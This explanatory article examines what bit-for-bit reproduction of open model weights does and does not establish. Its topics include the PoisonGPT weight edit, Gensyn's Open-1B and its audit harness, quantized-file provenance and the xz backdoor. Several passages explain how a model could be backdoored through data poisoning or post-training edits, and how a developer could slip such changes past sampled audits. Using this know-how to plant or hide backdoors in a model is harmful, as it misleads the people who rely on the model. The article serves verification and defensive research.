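# What bitwise reproduction of open model weights would and would not establish about safety

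## What a bit-for-bit match proves and what safety would also require

A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does. Many developers publish them on sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. A model is called open-weight if its weights are public but some or all of its training data and code are private. A fully open model comes with its weights, data and code, so an outsider with enough computing power can run the training again. If the new weights match the published ones in every bit, the rerun is a bitwise reproduction. This was long thought impractical for language models but is now feasible, which raises the question of how much someone deciding whether to use a model can learn from it.

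In 2023, *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, demonstrated the problem that reproduction addresses by changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an algorithm that rewrites a single factual association directly in the weights. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise answered much as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h" of the real group. On ToxiGen, a benchmark concerned with toxic language, the accuracy of the original and edited models differed by only 0.1%. This is unsurprising, since a toxicity test would not be expected to detect an error about the moon landing, but it shows that a tester finds this kind of edit only by happening to ask the right question.

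PoisonGPT did little harm. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), users downloaded the model just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh thought most of them knew what they were getting. Huynh and Hardouin also had a commercial motive, because their company, Mithril Security, was preparing AICert, a product to certify which data and code a model came from. Hugging Face's head of communications remarked on the advertising but agreed that training data should be openly documented and "verifiably connected to the model".

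*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to packaged software. The training data correspond roughly to the software's dependencies, the training code to its source code, training to the build, and the weights to the finished program. Publishers can write anything they like in a model card, the description they attach to a model. Releasing the data and code as well does not prove that they produced the weights. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, points out that a developer can release data and code alongside weights that came from somewhere else.

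### Training as a function

The corpus is all the text or other data on which a developer trains a model. The recipe is everything else that determines the result: code, settings, data order and random seeds. A seed is a number from which a program computes a random-looking sequence, and the same program with the same seed always produces the same sequence. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, together with the state of the optimizer, the part of the code that updates the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. In practice, two files that differ in even one bit will have different hashes.

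Training then becomes a function:

W = Train(D, C, s)

Here W stands for the final weights, D for the corpus, C for the code and settings, and s for the seeds. Data order has no separate letter because the code can compute it from the seeds. The idea predates today's large models. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a developer store hashes of the data, settings and initial weights in a signed record that a verifier could later use to check the training. It treated the result as fully determined by what the record contained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gave a more cautious description, calling the weights a "nearly-deterministic result" of the seed, settings and sequence of data.

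Rounding normally causes two honest runs of the same recipe to produce different weights. A computer stores most numbers to a limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order that depends on the hardware. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore included a noise term in their formal definition and held that no two runs return exactly the same weights. Exact matches are now possible. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the noise by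 fixing the order and rounding of every operation, even across different kinds of hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using matching hardware and software.

### Five claims

A person who hears that a model is "reproducible" may take this to mean several things at once. It helps to separate five claims, which keep these numbers from here on:

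1. W follows from D, C and s. Running the published training gives the published weights.
2. D is complete and its own origin is known, including any earlier material or models that went into making it.
3. Nobody planted anything harmful in D, C or s.
4. Training on such inputs gives acceptable behaviour.
5. The file a user runs is W.

Claim 3 concerns two kinds of attack in particular, poisoning and backdoors. Poisoning means placing material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, and editing the weights is another. Despite its name, PoisonGPT involved no poisoning in this sense, because Huynh and Hardouin did not alter the training data.

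A bitwise match proves claim 1. It does not prove any of the others, as a toy model makes plain.

### Two models with the same weight

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each "document" in its training corpus is a number. Training on a document moves the weight halfway to that number, so an honest corpus of 4 and then 8 takes the weight from 0 to 2 and then to 5. Suppose also that the model names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon if its weight is 5, and Gagarin if its weight is 6.

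The developer of model A trains it, obtains 5, changes it to 6 by hand and publishes the 6 with the corpus and code that produced the 5. Anyone who reruns the training gets 5 and knows that something is wrong. The developer of model B replaces the second document with a 10, so training takes the weight from 0 to 2 and then to 6. This developer publishes the 6 with the corpus that produced it, and every rerun, on any machine, produces 6.

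The two published weights are identical and produce the same false answers, but only one model passes the check, because the check tests whether the published inputs reproduce the weights. In a real model with billions of weights, an edit and a poisoned corpus are very unlikely to arrive at the same values, but they can produce the same behaviour. The poison makes up half of the corpus in this example, but researchers have planted backdoors in experiments with a few hundred documents.

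| What the developer did | Published start | Published corpus | Published weight | Rerun gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the weight after training | 0 | 4, 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Poisoned the corpus | 0 | 4, 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Chose a convenient starting weight | 4 | 4, 8 | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows a loophole in claim 1. With the honest corpus and a starting weight of 4, training also ends at 6. In the extreme case, described by Choi and colleagues, a dishonest developer declares that the weights had their final values from the start. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license training data, describes a subtler version in which a developer could train first on a private dataset and then openly on the trust's. It proposed a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. Choi and colleagues found such tests too loose, since an attacker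 can choose weights that look random and still suit the attack.

A stricter rule is to make the code compute the starting weights from the seed, so that a verifier can regenerate them exactly. Choi and colleagues also derived the seed from the corpus, by hashing every document and then hashing the results together with a number that the developer picks. Changing one bit of one document then changes both the starting weights and the data order. A developer who wants to pass off a false corpus as the source of existing weights can only guess at inputs that would produce them. The rule does not stop model B's developer, who poisons the corpus before computing the seed.

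Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, so it starts from that model's weights rather than random ones. A match for a fine-tuned model therefore shows only that the further training was as described, and the original model needs a separate check.

### What a match rules out

With the starting weights settled, claim 1 excludes three attacks that a user of an ordinary open-weight model has to take on trust.

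The first is training on undisclosed data. An extra document changes the updates and therefore the final bits. If it changed no bits, it would have had no effect on the model. The second is an edit after training, as in PoisonGPT. The third is a substituted file, where someone with access to a developer's account or to the hub replaces the genuine weights. This threat is realistic, since Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. A verifier who compares the file on the hub with a rerun will find the substitution, whoever made it.

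An attacker can still pass the rerun by including the attack in the published training material. For example, Model A's developer could add a last line to the training code that turns 5 into 6. The rerun would then match, but anyone could read the line. Much of the practical value of reproduction is that it moves the attack into published material, where somebody may find it, though this isn't guaranteed.

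All of this depends on the match being exact. Before exact replay was available, verifiers accepted a rerun that came close enough. In the test that Choi and colleagues adopted, a verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next, measures the distance between the new weights and the reported ones, and divides it by the average distance the weights moved in the two versions of the segment. A ratio below a chosen tolerance counts as a pass. In their experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, this kind of retraining exposed fairly large additions of data, such as 5% from a different source added to a single segment. But they conceded that their methods would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places and could not detect small changes to the weights, which may be all that a backdoor requires. Xia and colleagues similarly object to tolerances because an attacker can accumulate small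 shifts while staying within the permitted range throughout.

Comparing performance is an even weaker test. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI on Google's chips and software. They aimed to match it on the metrics that matter "rather than bit-for-bit", and they succeeded despite changing two details of the original recipe. They used one learning-rate schedule where the institute had stitched two together, and they trained on the publicly released data mix. The match served their purpose, which was to show that the software works, but it is weak evidence of provenance. If a model trained with a changed recipe can pass the comparison, a model with an edit the size of PoisonGPT's would also pass.

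Few people can afford to repeat a whole training run, so verifiers use replay audits, in which they recompute one or more training steps from a checkpoint and compare the result with the published record. Claim 1 follows in full only if the replayed steps together cover the run from the starting weights to the end. Replaying a sample of steps gives only a probability of catching a falsified one. Xia and colleagues calculate that an auditor who picks 10 steps at random out of 200 has a 5% chance of picking a falsified step if there is one, and about a 41% chance if there are ten.

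### Where the other claims need their own evidence

The researchers who build these systems mostly state the limits correctly, though not always alongside their claims about what the systems can do. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audited run proves "the model was trained exactly as declared", which is only claim 1. They also present exact replay as an answer to injected biases and backdoors. It works for a backdoor introduced through undisclosed data or a secret edit, but not for one in the declared corpus. Xia and colleagues put harmful data that the developer has openly committed to out of scope, and use it in their simulations only as a negative control, where the audit should reject nothing. By their account, a passed audit establishes consistency with the records but not the quality of the final model.

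Aguirre and Millet are less consistent. Their system uses a security chip, rather than reruns, to certify which inputs went into fine-tuning and which weights came out. They write that a verifier can thereby attest that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but later correctly acknowledge that the project does not yet address the detection of poisoned models and datasets. The earlier statement is wrong because a certificate that binds the weights to a poisoned dataset is still valid. They infer claim 3 from claim 1, which is an easy mistake to make.

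Claim 2 also covers steps that happen before any rerun begins. A match shows that no further document was needed to get from the inputs to the weights. But the rerun starts with the corpus as the training code read it, after others have collected, filtered and perhaps rewritten the text. If another model generated part of that text, that model's training is outside the function.

Claim 4 can fail even without an attacker. When Amirkhanyan and colleagues retrained the Allen Institute's model, their version seemed to outperform the original. Tests on text held out from training revealed a fault in the data-loading code and showed that the apparent gain was memorization. An exact rerun of the same code would have reproduced the fault. Learning how a model behaves requires testing its behaviour, though PoisonGPT showed how much such tests can miss.

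Claim 5 is the easiest to check. A user computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the hash of the weights that the verifiers reproduced. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the roughly 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B in about one second and the 2,276 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-405B in 32 minutes. They propose that publishers also sign their models and enter the signatures in a public log, so that users can check whether they are receiving the same file as everyone else. But fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the signing option that the hub already offered. A signature would have helped against the missing "h" in "EleuterAI" only if the user had checked who signed, and Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone doesn't show how a model was produced or what it does.

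## Open-1B: a language model whose training can be replayed bit for bit

In September 2026 Gensyn, a machine learning company, released Open-1B, a small language model whose training outsiders can replay one step at a time. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 80,957 steps. In each step, the training code reads a batch of text and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Training took 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 processors. Gensyn published the final weights, the corpus, the training code, a checkpoint from every 100th step and an audit harness, a program that replays a step and compares the outcome with the published record.

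Developers of other fully open models publish much of the same material, but nobody, including the developers, can use it to recover exactly the same weights. The Allen Institute for AI reran the first 37,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, from the same starting weights. The rerun's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, states that the new checkpoints "aren't identical to the original run" because training is non-deterministic. A mismatch in an outsider's rerun is therefore not evidence of tampering, since even an honest developer's rerun can fail to match.

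### Checking training before exact replay

Earlier methods allowed for rounding noise by accepting near matches. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites work showing that a cheat could exploit this allowance to forge a record in proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) write in *Pots* that Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training-data method fails to detect backdoors. They propose that an auditor instead repeat each training step as soon as the developer has taken it, but update only the model's last layers, which makes the check about three times as fast as the step itself. The auditor still accepts any difference below a threshold. The attackers in their tests poisoned at least 10% of a batch, a large share that is easier to detect than a smaller one.

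Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the noise instead. In their method, the developer logs its rounding decisions so that an auditor with different hardware can round the same way. The developer also stores hashes of successive training states, so that in a dispute the two sides can find the first step where their results differ. Gensyn's approach needs no rounding log because it makes every machine round identically.

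### Getting identical bits from different machines

Most machine learning software has a deterministic mode, in which a program returns the same result every time it runs on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "reproducibility" for a stronger property: identical bits on different hardware, such as a data-centre processor and a laptop. An auditor who doesn't own 48 H100s needs this stronger property.

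Gensyn makes training replayable bit for bit with RepOps, its library of arithmetic operations. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced the library along with a verification protocol. At that time, RepOps gave matching results only if each party used a single graphics processor, and training DistilBERT, a small model, took up to 300% longer on some machines. Arun and colleagues left training on several processors to future work, which resulted in Open-1B.

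RepOps removes the differences between machines one at a time. Machines can differ in the order they add numbers, so RepOps adds the terms of every sum in the same order on every machine, even where another order would be faster.

The expression a × b + c causes a similar problem. Some hardware computes it in a single "fused" operation and rounds once, while other hardware rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. A fused operation subtracts 5.60 before rounding and returns 0.0088. A machine that rounds the product first gets 5.61 and returns 0.01. The method normally depends on the compiler, so RepOps forces every compiler to use the unfused version.

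Apple's graphics processors treat subnormals (numbers extremely close to zero) as zero, while Nvidia's processors and ordinary CPUs keep them by default. RepOps can't make Apple's hardware keep them, so it sets them to zero on every machine. Donaghy and colleagues say their general approach is to make every machine match the behaviour of the least capable one.

Random numbers make replay harder because each manufacturer supplies its own generator, so the same seed produces different sequences on different hardware. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on the processor or what it computed before. The training run needs random numbers only for the starting weights and the order of the data, and it generates all of them from a single seed, 42, which is a common default (a later section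 covers attacks through seeds). Generating them from the seed also prevents the developer from supplying convenient starting weights.

An auditor also has to read the same text in the same order as the cluster did. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of processors changes. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining a single stream of text before dividing it among processors. Random draws from the seed determine which source supplies the next document and the order of documents within each source. The code then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into numbered windows of about 4,096 tokens. Adding processors changes which of them reads window 500, but not the text in that window or the training step it belongs to.

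The last difficulty arises when processors combine their work. Each processor calculates a gradient, a list showing how the prediction error would change with each weight, and the cluster averages the gradients before updating the weights. Open-1B's cluster had six machines with eight processors each. The code adds the eight gradients within each machine in numerical order, then adds the six machine totals in pairs. If the machines are numbered 0 to 5, the sum is ((0 + 1) + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5). CPUs and Nvidia's processors can give results that differ in the last digit when they divide by a number such as six, so the code multiplies by a stored value of one sixth. When Donaghy and colleagues compared Nvidia's standard software for combining gradients with a simple sum on one device, the results agreed to about one part in 100 billion but were not bitwise identical.

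### Replaying one step

For most of the run, a step covered 4,718,592 tokens. Each of the 48 processors read six small batches of four windows. The audit harness does the same work on one device, one small batch after another:

1. It loads a checkpoint, which in Open-1B's case also records the position in the data stream.
2. It reads the six small batches that belonged to the cluster's first processor and adds up their gradients.
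3. It does the same for the other seven processors of the first machine, adding each to the running total, and averages the result.
4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the machine totals in the same pairs as the cluster did.
5. It passes the final average to the optimizer, which updates the weights.
6. It computes a hash of the new state and compares it with the hash that Gensyn published for that step.

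The harness needs to keep only a few totals at once and can move those it isn't using to disk, so the job fits on one machine. Donaghy and colleagues list Nvidia GPUs, x86 and ARM CPUs, and Apple's chips as supported hardware.

Gensyn published a hash of the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients for every training step. An auditor can use a hash to check whether a replayed step matches the original, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so the replay has to start from a checkpoint. Checkpoints are 100 steps apart. To check step 5,050, an auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and replay fifty steps. The natural unit of work is therefore the stretch from one checkpoint to the next, and the run has 810 of them.

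On its own, the final hash is only a commitment, which prevents Gensyn from later changing its account of how it trained the model. The proof comes from people who recompute the hash, although Donaghy and colleagues write as though the hash itself proved the account.

### What exactness costs

Fixing the order of every operation gives up much of the speed of graphics processors. On Gensyn's six machines, a well-optimised version of the same training in PyTorch, the standard software, processed 1.136 million tokens per second. The reproducible version processed 217,500, so it was 5.2 times slower. On a single machine it was 6.8 times slower. The gap narrows on a larger cluster only because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the slow network between the machines.

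These figures exclude hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. With hashing on, as it was in the real run, throughput fell to 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch without hashing. Donaghy and colleagues think they can remove most of the time hashing adds by doing it on the graphics processors. The run used about 5% of the processors' theoretical peak, against 27% for PyTorch on the same cluster. At PyTorch's speed, the cluster could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens in 27.8 days.

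Donaghy and colleagues kept the slowdown to this level by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers instead of the usual 16-bit numbers. Reproducible training in 16 bits was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The coarser numbers also made Open-1B's prediction error drift from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run on the same data. By the end, the difference was about 0.2 nats, and Open-1B's error was about 2.6 nats.

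Open-1B is weak for its size. On a standard set of ten tasks it averages 50.1, while OLMo 2 1B averages 61.5 at the same stage of training. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scores 30.0 against 50.1. It does better on a few tests, including a set of hard school science questions (36.2 against 26.1). The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 1B on ten times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that exact arithmetic makes a model worse. But Open-1B's shorter training was partly a result of the overhead, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a better model and one that outsiders can audit.

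The computing overhead may fall. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an essay on what reproducible builds should mean for AI, calls exactness a "tractable engineering problem" and cites progress in running models rather than training them. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab got an 8-billion-parameter model to return identical bits in 1,000 repeated runs, but this reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, then cut the loss to about 34%. Training on varied hardware is harder, but Gensyn's code is at an early stage and may also improve.

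### How much of the run auditors have to check

Donaghy and colleagues accept that one person with ordinary hardware cannot replay the whole run. They propose that many auditors each replay some steps and pool their results. How much a partial audit is worth depends on how many steps a cheat has to falsify. If auditors replay a randomly chosen share q of the steps, and f steps are false, the probability that they catch at least one is approximately

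1 − (1 − q)^f

| Share of steps audited | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 810 steps) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A weight edit belongs in the column for one false step, not the right-hand column, where sampling looks attractive. A dishonest developer could train normally up to some step, edit the weights as Huynh and Hardouin did for PoisonGPT, publish the edited weights as the outcome of that step, and resume normal training. Every other step would then replay perfectly. The edit is most likely to survive at the very end, where no later training can undo it, so an auditor with little time should start with the 57 steps after the last regular checkpoint. But a dishonest developer could anticipate this and make the edit earlier.

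Secretly poisoned data might also fit into a single training step. A typical step uses 1,152 windows of text, which is plenty of room for the few hundred documents that researchers have used to plant backdoors. But a backdoor learned in one step might not last through the rest of training.

The formula also assumes that auditors pick steps independently, but in practice they will replay whole stretches between checkpoints. Suppose they choose 8 of the 810 stretches at random, again about 1% of the run, and a cheat has packed 100 false steps into one stretch. The auditors then have about a 1% chance of catching any false step, compared with the 63% the formula gives.

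For these reasons, a user worried about tampering needs the whole run covered, which is a large but not unreasonable job. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how long a replay takes, but their throughput on a single machine implies that one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 25 hours for a stretch of 100 steps. The whole run would take one H100 about two and a half years, and a laptop far longer. Because every stretch starts from a published checkpoint, auditors can work in parallel. With an H100 each, 810 people could finish in about two days, the time needed for a stretch in the last tenth of the run, where steps are twice as large. A university or government institute with a cluster like Gensyn's could do the whole job alone in about a month.

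Volunteers would have to coordinate, because if each picked a stretch at random, 810 replays would cover only about 63% of the run, and covering all of it would take about 5,900 on average. They would also have to trust one another to some extent, because others can confirm a reported match only by repeating the work, and a dishonest developer could pose as many auditors who all report matches. A reported mismatch is easier to check, since anyone can replay the same step.

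*Verde*, Gensyn's short account of its protocol of the same name, describes a way to buy computation from suppliers the buyer doesn't trust. Several suppliers do the same job, and if their answers differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement and recomputes only that part. The buyer gets the right answer as long as one supplier is honest. Open-1B could be checked in a similar way, with one trustworthy outsider rerunning the entire training. If the final hashes agreed, that would confirm the original result. If they didn't, the per-step hashes would identify the disputed step, which anyone could then replay.

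### Who has audited Open-1B

Gensyn itself ran all the repeated steps that Donaghy and colleagues report. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times, and each time Gensyn restarted from the latest checkpoint and compared the hashes of the steps it had to repeat. If each restart went back by no more than 100 steps, these comparisons covered at most 600 of the 80,957 steps, or less than 1%. They were a useful test of the software, but Gensyn was checking its own work on its own cluster, so they couldn't expose a dishonest developer or show whether other kinds of hardware produce the same bits.

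As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a count of audited steps or an audit by anyone outside Gensyn. The release links to an audit app, which may keep its own count. There is little sign of a public campaign to complete the audit. In mid-November, the news and research lists on Gensyn's front page, *machines that predict the future*, were mostly about prediction markets and didn't mention Open-1B.

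Outsiders can check claim 1, that the published training gives the published weights, for Open-1B, but so far none are known to have done so. Being able to check still has some value, because a developer who publishes a hash for every step takes a considerable risk by falsifying one. A single auditor could find the false hash years later and prove it to everyone. But this risk deters falsification only if there is a realistic prospect that somebody will check.

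### What a complete audit would tell the auditor

Donaghy and colleagues concede that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model, but write that it lets an auditor "be absolutely certain which biases may be present". On a generous reading, they mean that whatever biases the model has must come from the declared data and code. That is claim 1, and a complete audit would establish it. Taken literally, the sentence is wrong, because an auditor who knew which documents the model was trained on would not necessarily know what it learned from them. The corpus has 332 million documents, and looking at one every second, day and night, would take more than ten years. Donaghy and colleagues themselves say that some biases in open-weight models are "difficult, if not impossible, to detect" until somebody studies the particular subject. Publishing the corpus gives researchers somewhere to look, but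 they still have to study the subject.

They are more careful about backdoors in the same passage, writing only that an audit can detect attacks "that use undisclosed data". That leaves open claim 3, that nobody planted anything harmful in the inputs.

Claim 2 concerns where the corpus came from, and here the audit begins rather late. Gensyn combined four public datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Share of tokens |
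|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages | 66.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 13.3% |
| The Stack v2 | Program code | 12.0% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Science and mathematics | 8.0% |

Donaghy and colleagues relied on the filtering that the makers of these datasets had already done and added only three simple filters. They kept FineWeb-Edu pages with an educational score of at least 3, limited the code to permissively licensed files of at most one megabyte, and dropped empty documents. They didn't search for duplicates across the datasets. Other people had decided which web pages to collect and which to discard, partly using models that score quality, before the first step that an auditor can replay. Someone could have slipped poisoned pages into one of the four datasets without Gensyn's knowledge.

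The exact record would be useful if someone later discovered such pages. The run used about 89% of the corpus and no document more than once. Because the seed determines the data stream, a researcher can work out whether a suspect document was used and at which step. The researcher could then compare checkpoints from before and after that step, or retrain from the earlier one without the document. With ordinary open models, rerunning the same steps introduces small differences unrelated to the document.

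The evaluations of Open-1B measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model is safe to use, so they don't test claim 4, that the inputs lead to acceptable behaviour. Open-1B is also a base model, which only continues text. Developers normally turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on instructions, example answers and feedback. Gensyn did no post-training, so anyone who wants an assistant has to add it, and the existing audit won't cover the result. Post-training is also harder to replay exactly when it includes reinforcement learning, as it often does. The model then generates text and learns from a score for it, so an auditor has to reproduce that text as well as the updates. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the SGLang team has achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning together with a project called slime, which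 suggests that someone could produce an auditable assistant.

A more awkward gap is that Donaghy and colleagues published the training code but describe RepOps, the library underneath it, as proprietary. Outsiders can't search its source for an attack, as they can with the training code. If a function in RepOps changed the weights at step 40,000, it would do so in the original run and in every replay, and all the hashes would agree. Nothing suggests that Gensyn has done this, and researchers can often work out what compiled code does. But someone who audits Open-1B because they don't want to take Gensyn's word for it still has to rely on Gensyn's closed library. The xz backdoor, discussed in the next section, shows why that matters.

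A second, independently written version of the library would largely solve the problem, since a hidden function would be unlikely to appear in both. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes an open-source library, built by Microsoft researchers, for training that produces identical bits on different machines. It uses correct rounding (returning the representable number closest to the true result) and makes results independent of the order in which hardware carries out operations. The library wouldn't reproduce Open-1B without changes, because two libraries can each be consistent and still follow different conventions. Someone would have to adapt it to Gensyn's order of addition, treatment of subnormals and other conventions.

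Auditors will also need the version of the library that produced Open-1B for as long as they want to check the model. According to Gensyn's documentation for a related product, which uses RepOps to run models, an update changed the exact output of one operation, so some older records may no longer verify with the current version.

### The files that people run

Even a complete audit covers only the full-precision weights, which many people never run. They download a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision, often about four bits each, so that the model fits on a home computer. Someone other than the developer usually makes this version. Claim 5, that the file a user runs is W, is then false, and comparing hashes doesn't help because a quantized file has a different hash even if the conversion was honest. The user needs to know that the file was made from W, which requires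 reproducing the conversion.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how often this is possible. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, and excluded two that held no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it and know that a mismatch was meaningful. The format has no field for the compiler and hardware, so the metadata alone could not have been enough, and none of the model cards supplied the missing information.

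Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the files in four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any of the common four-bit files from the disclosed information alone. After they worked out two missing settings, 7 of 8 files matched bit for bit on Intel-type processors and 5 of 8 on ARM. One of the settings was whether the compiler fuses multiplication and addition, a choice that RepOps also has to force. A single non-default compiler setting made the conversion give identical results on all the platforms they tested, and it worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure.

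If a conversion can't be reproduced exactly, auditors have to accept differences within some tolerance. Liu and Tsai found that when honest conversions on different machines may differ, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without being noticed, and a targeted edit could escape their statistical test altogether. They also point out that repeating a conversion gives no protection if the full-precision weights are malicious, since an honest conversion preserves the problem. For Open-1B, replaying all of the training would at least rule out a secret edit to those weights. Whoever converts the model would then need to publish the exact settings and any calibration data so that users can trace their file back to the audited run.

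## The xz backdoor: what reproducible builds did and did not protect

Software distributors had to match published files to published inputs long before model developers did. Most people who use open-source software install binaries, files of machine code that somebody else compiled from the source and that a person can't easily read. Reproducible Builds, a non-profit project that began with the Debian Linux distribution, has spent more than ten years making compilation repeatable, so that anyone can check a binary by compiling the source again.

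Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe a check in which several independent builders compile the same source and each publishes a hash of the binary. Users compare their own download with those hashes and reject it if it doesn't match. An attacker who breaks into a distributor's servers and tampers with the compilation then has to break into the other builders' machines too.

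People in the project describe its aims modestly. *What is the goal of reproducible builds?* (Wiedemann, 2019) gives the aim as reducing the likelihood of running software that somebody corrupted during the build. Cascadian (2026), in *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, tells an audience that the method gives "strong confidence" that a binary came from a given source, then adds "probably!" This is the software version of claim 1, that the published inputs give the published output. Confidence in the source itself has to come from auditing the code or, more likely, from "implicitly trusting its developers", as Lamb and Zacchiroli write, and in 2024 one of the xz developers turned out to be an attacker.

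### The attack on xz Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful patches in October 2021. One of the first appeared to fix a reproducible-builds problem. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a first release in March 2023.

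On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added binary files containing hidden machine code to the project's repository, the public record of its source and every change to it. The files looked like test data, which a decompression library needs, including deliberately damaged files. The project's notes had long explained that people had made many of its test files by hand, so there was no better "source code" than the files themselves.

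The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the bundle of source files that many distributors download and compile. The archive included a build script that was not in the repository. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that extra lines in that script unpacked the hidden code from the test files during compilation and inserted it into liblzma. Debian and several other distributions had modified OpenSSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote machine, and their versions loaded liblzma indirectly. On those systems the hidden code replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check keys, which let the attacker run commands on the machine without logging in.

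A debugging tool detected memory errors caused by the first version. Jia Tan replaced the test files with corrected ones, claiming that the originals had come from random data on one machine and that the new ones used "a constant seed" to make them easier to reproduce. A reviewer could have tested that claim by asking for the seed and the generating program.

Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.299 seconds without it. Freund published the discovery on 29 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then, the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux distributions.

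### Rebuilding from the release archive

An independent builder who compiled the bad release archive in the same way as Debian would almost certainly have produced the same binary, backdoor included. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, rebuilt the core packages of NixOS, another Linux distribution, as they stood at 17 points between 2017 and 2023, and xz came out identical every time. Jia Tan's additions are unlikely to have changed this, because they unpacked the same code from the same files in every build.

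The script inserted the backdoor only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines, with the usual compiler and linker, during the build of a Debian package or an RPM, the format Fedora uses. Freund thought the last condition was probably there to hinder investigators. Someone who compiled the archive by hand would have got a clean library, but would have expected it to differ from Debian's anyway because the settings were different. Debian's own tests compile each package twice and vary the clock, host name, language and kernel between builds. Freund lists none of these as a condition for inserting the code, so both builds would have contained the backdoor.

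Reproducible builds did help with the clean-up. Debian's build machines might have been running the backdoored version of xz, which an attacker could have used to tamper with other packages. Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, rebuilt updates for Debian's stable release and got identical bits for everything tested, but did not test the previous release. Reproducible Builds (2024) concluded in its March report that Debian could say with some confidence that nobody had interfered with those builds. The method suited this task because it can detect changes introduced between the source and the binary.

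### Comparing the archive with the repository

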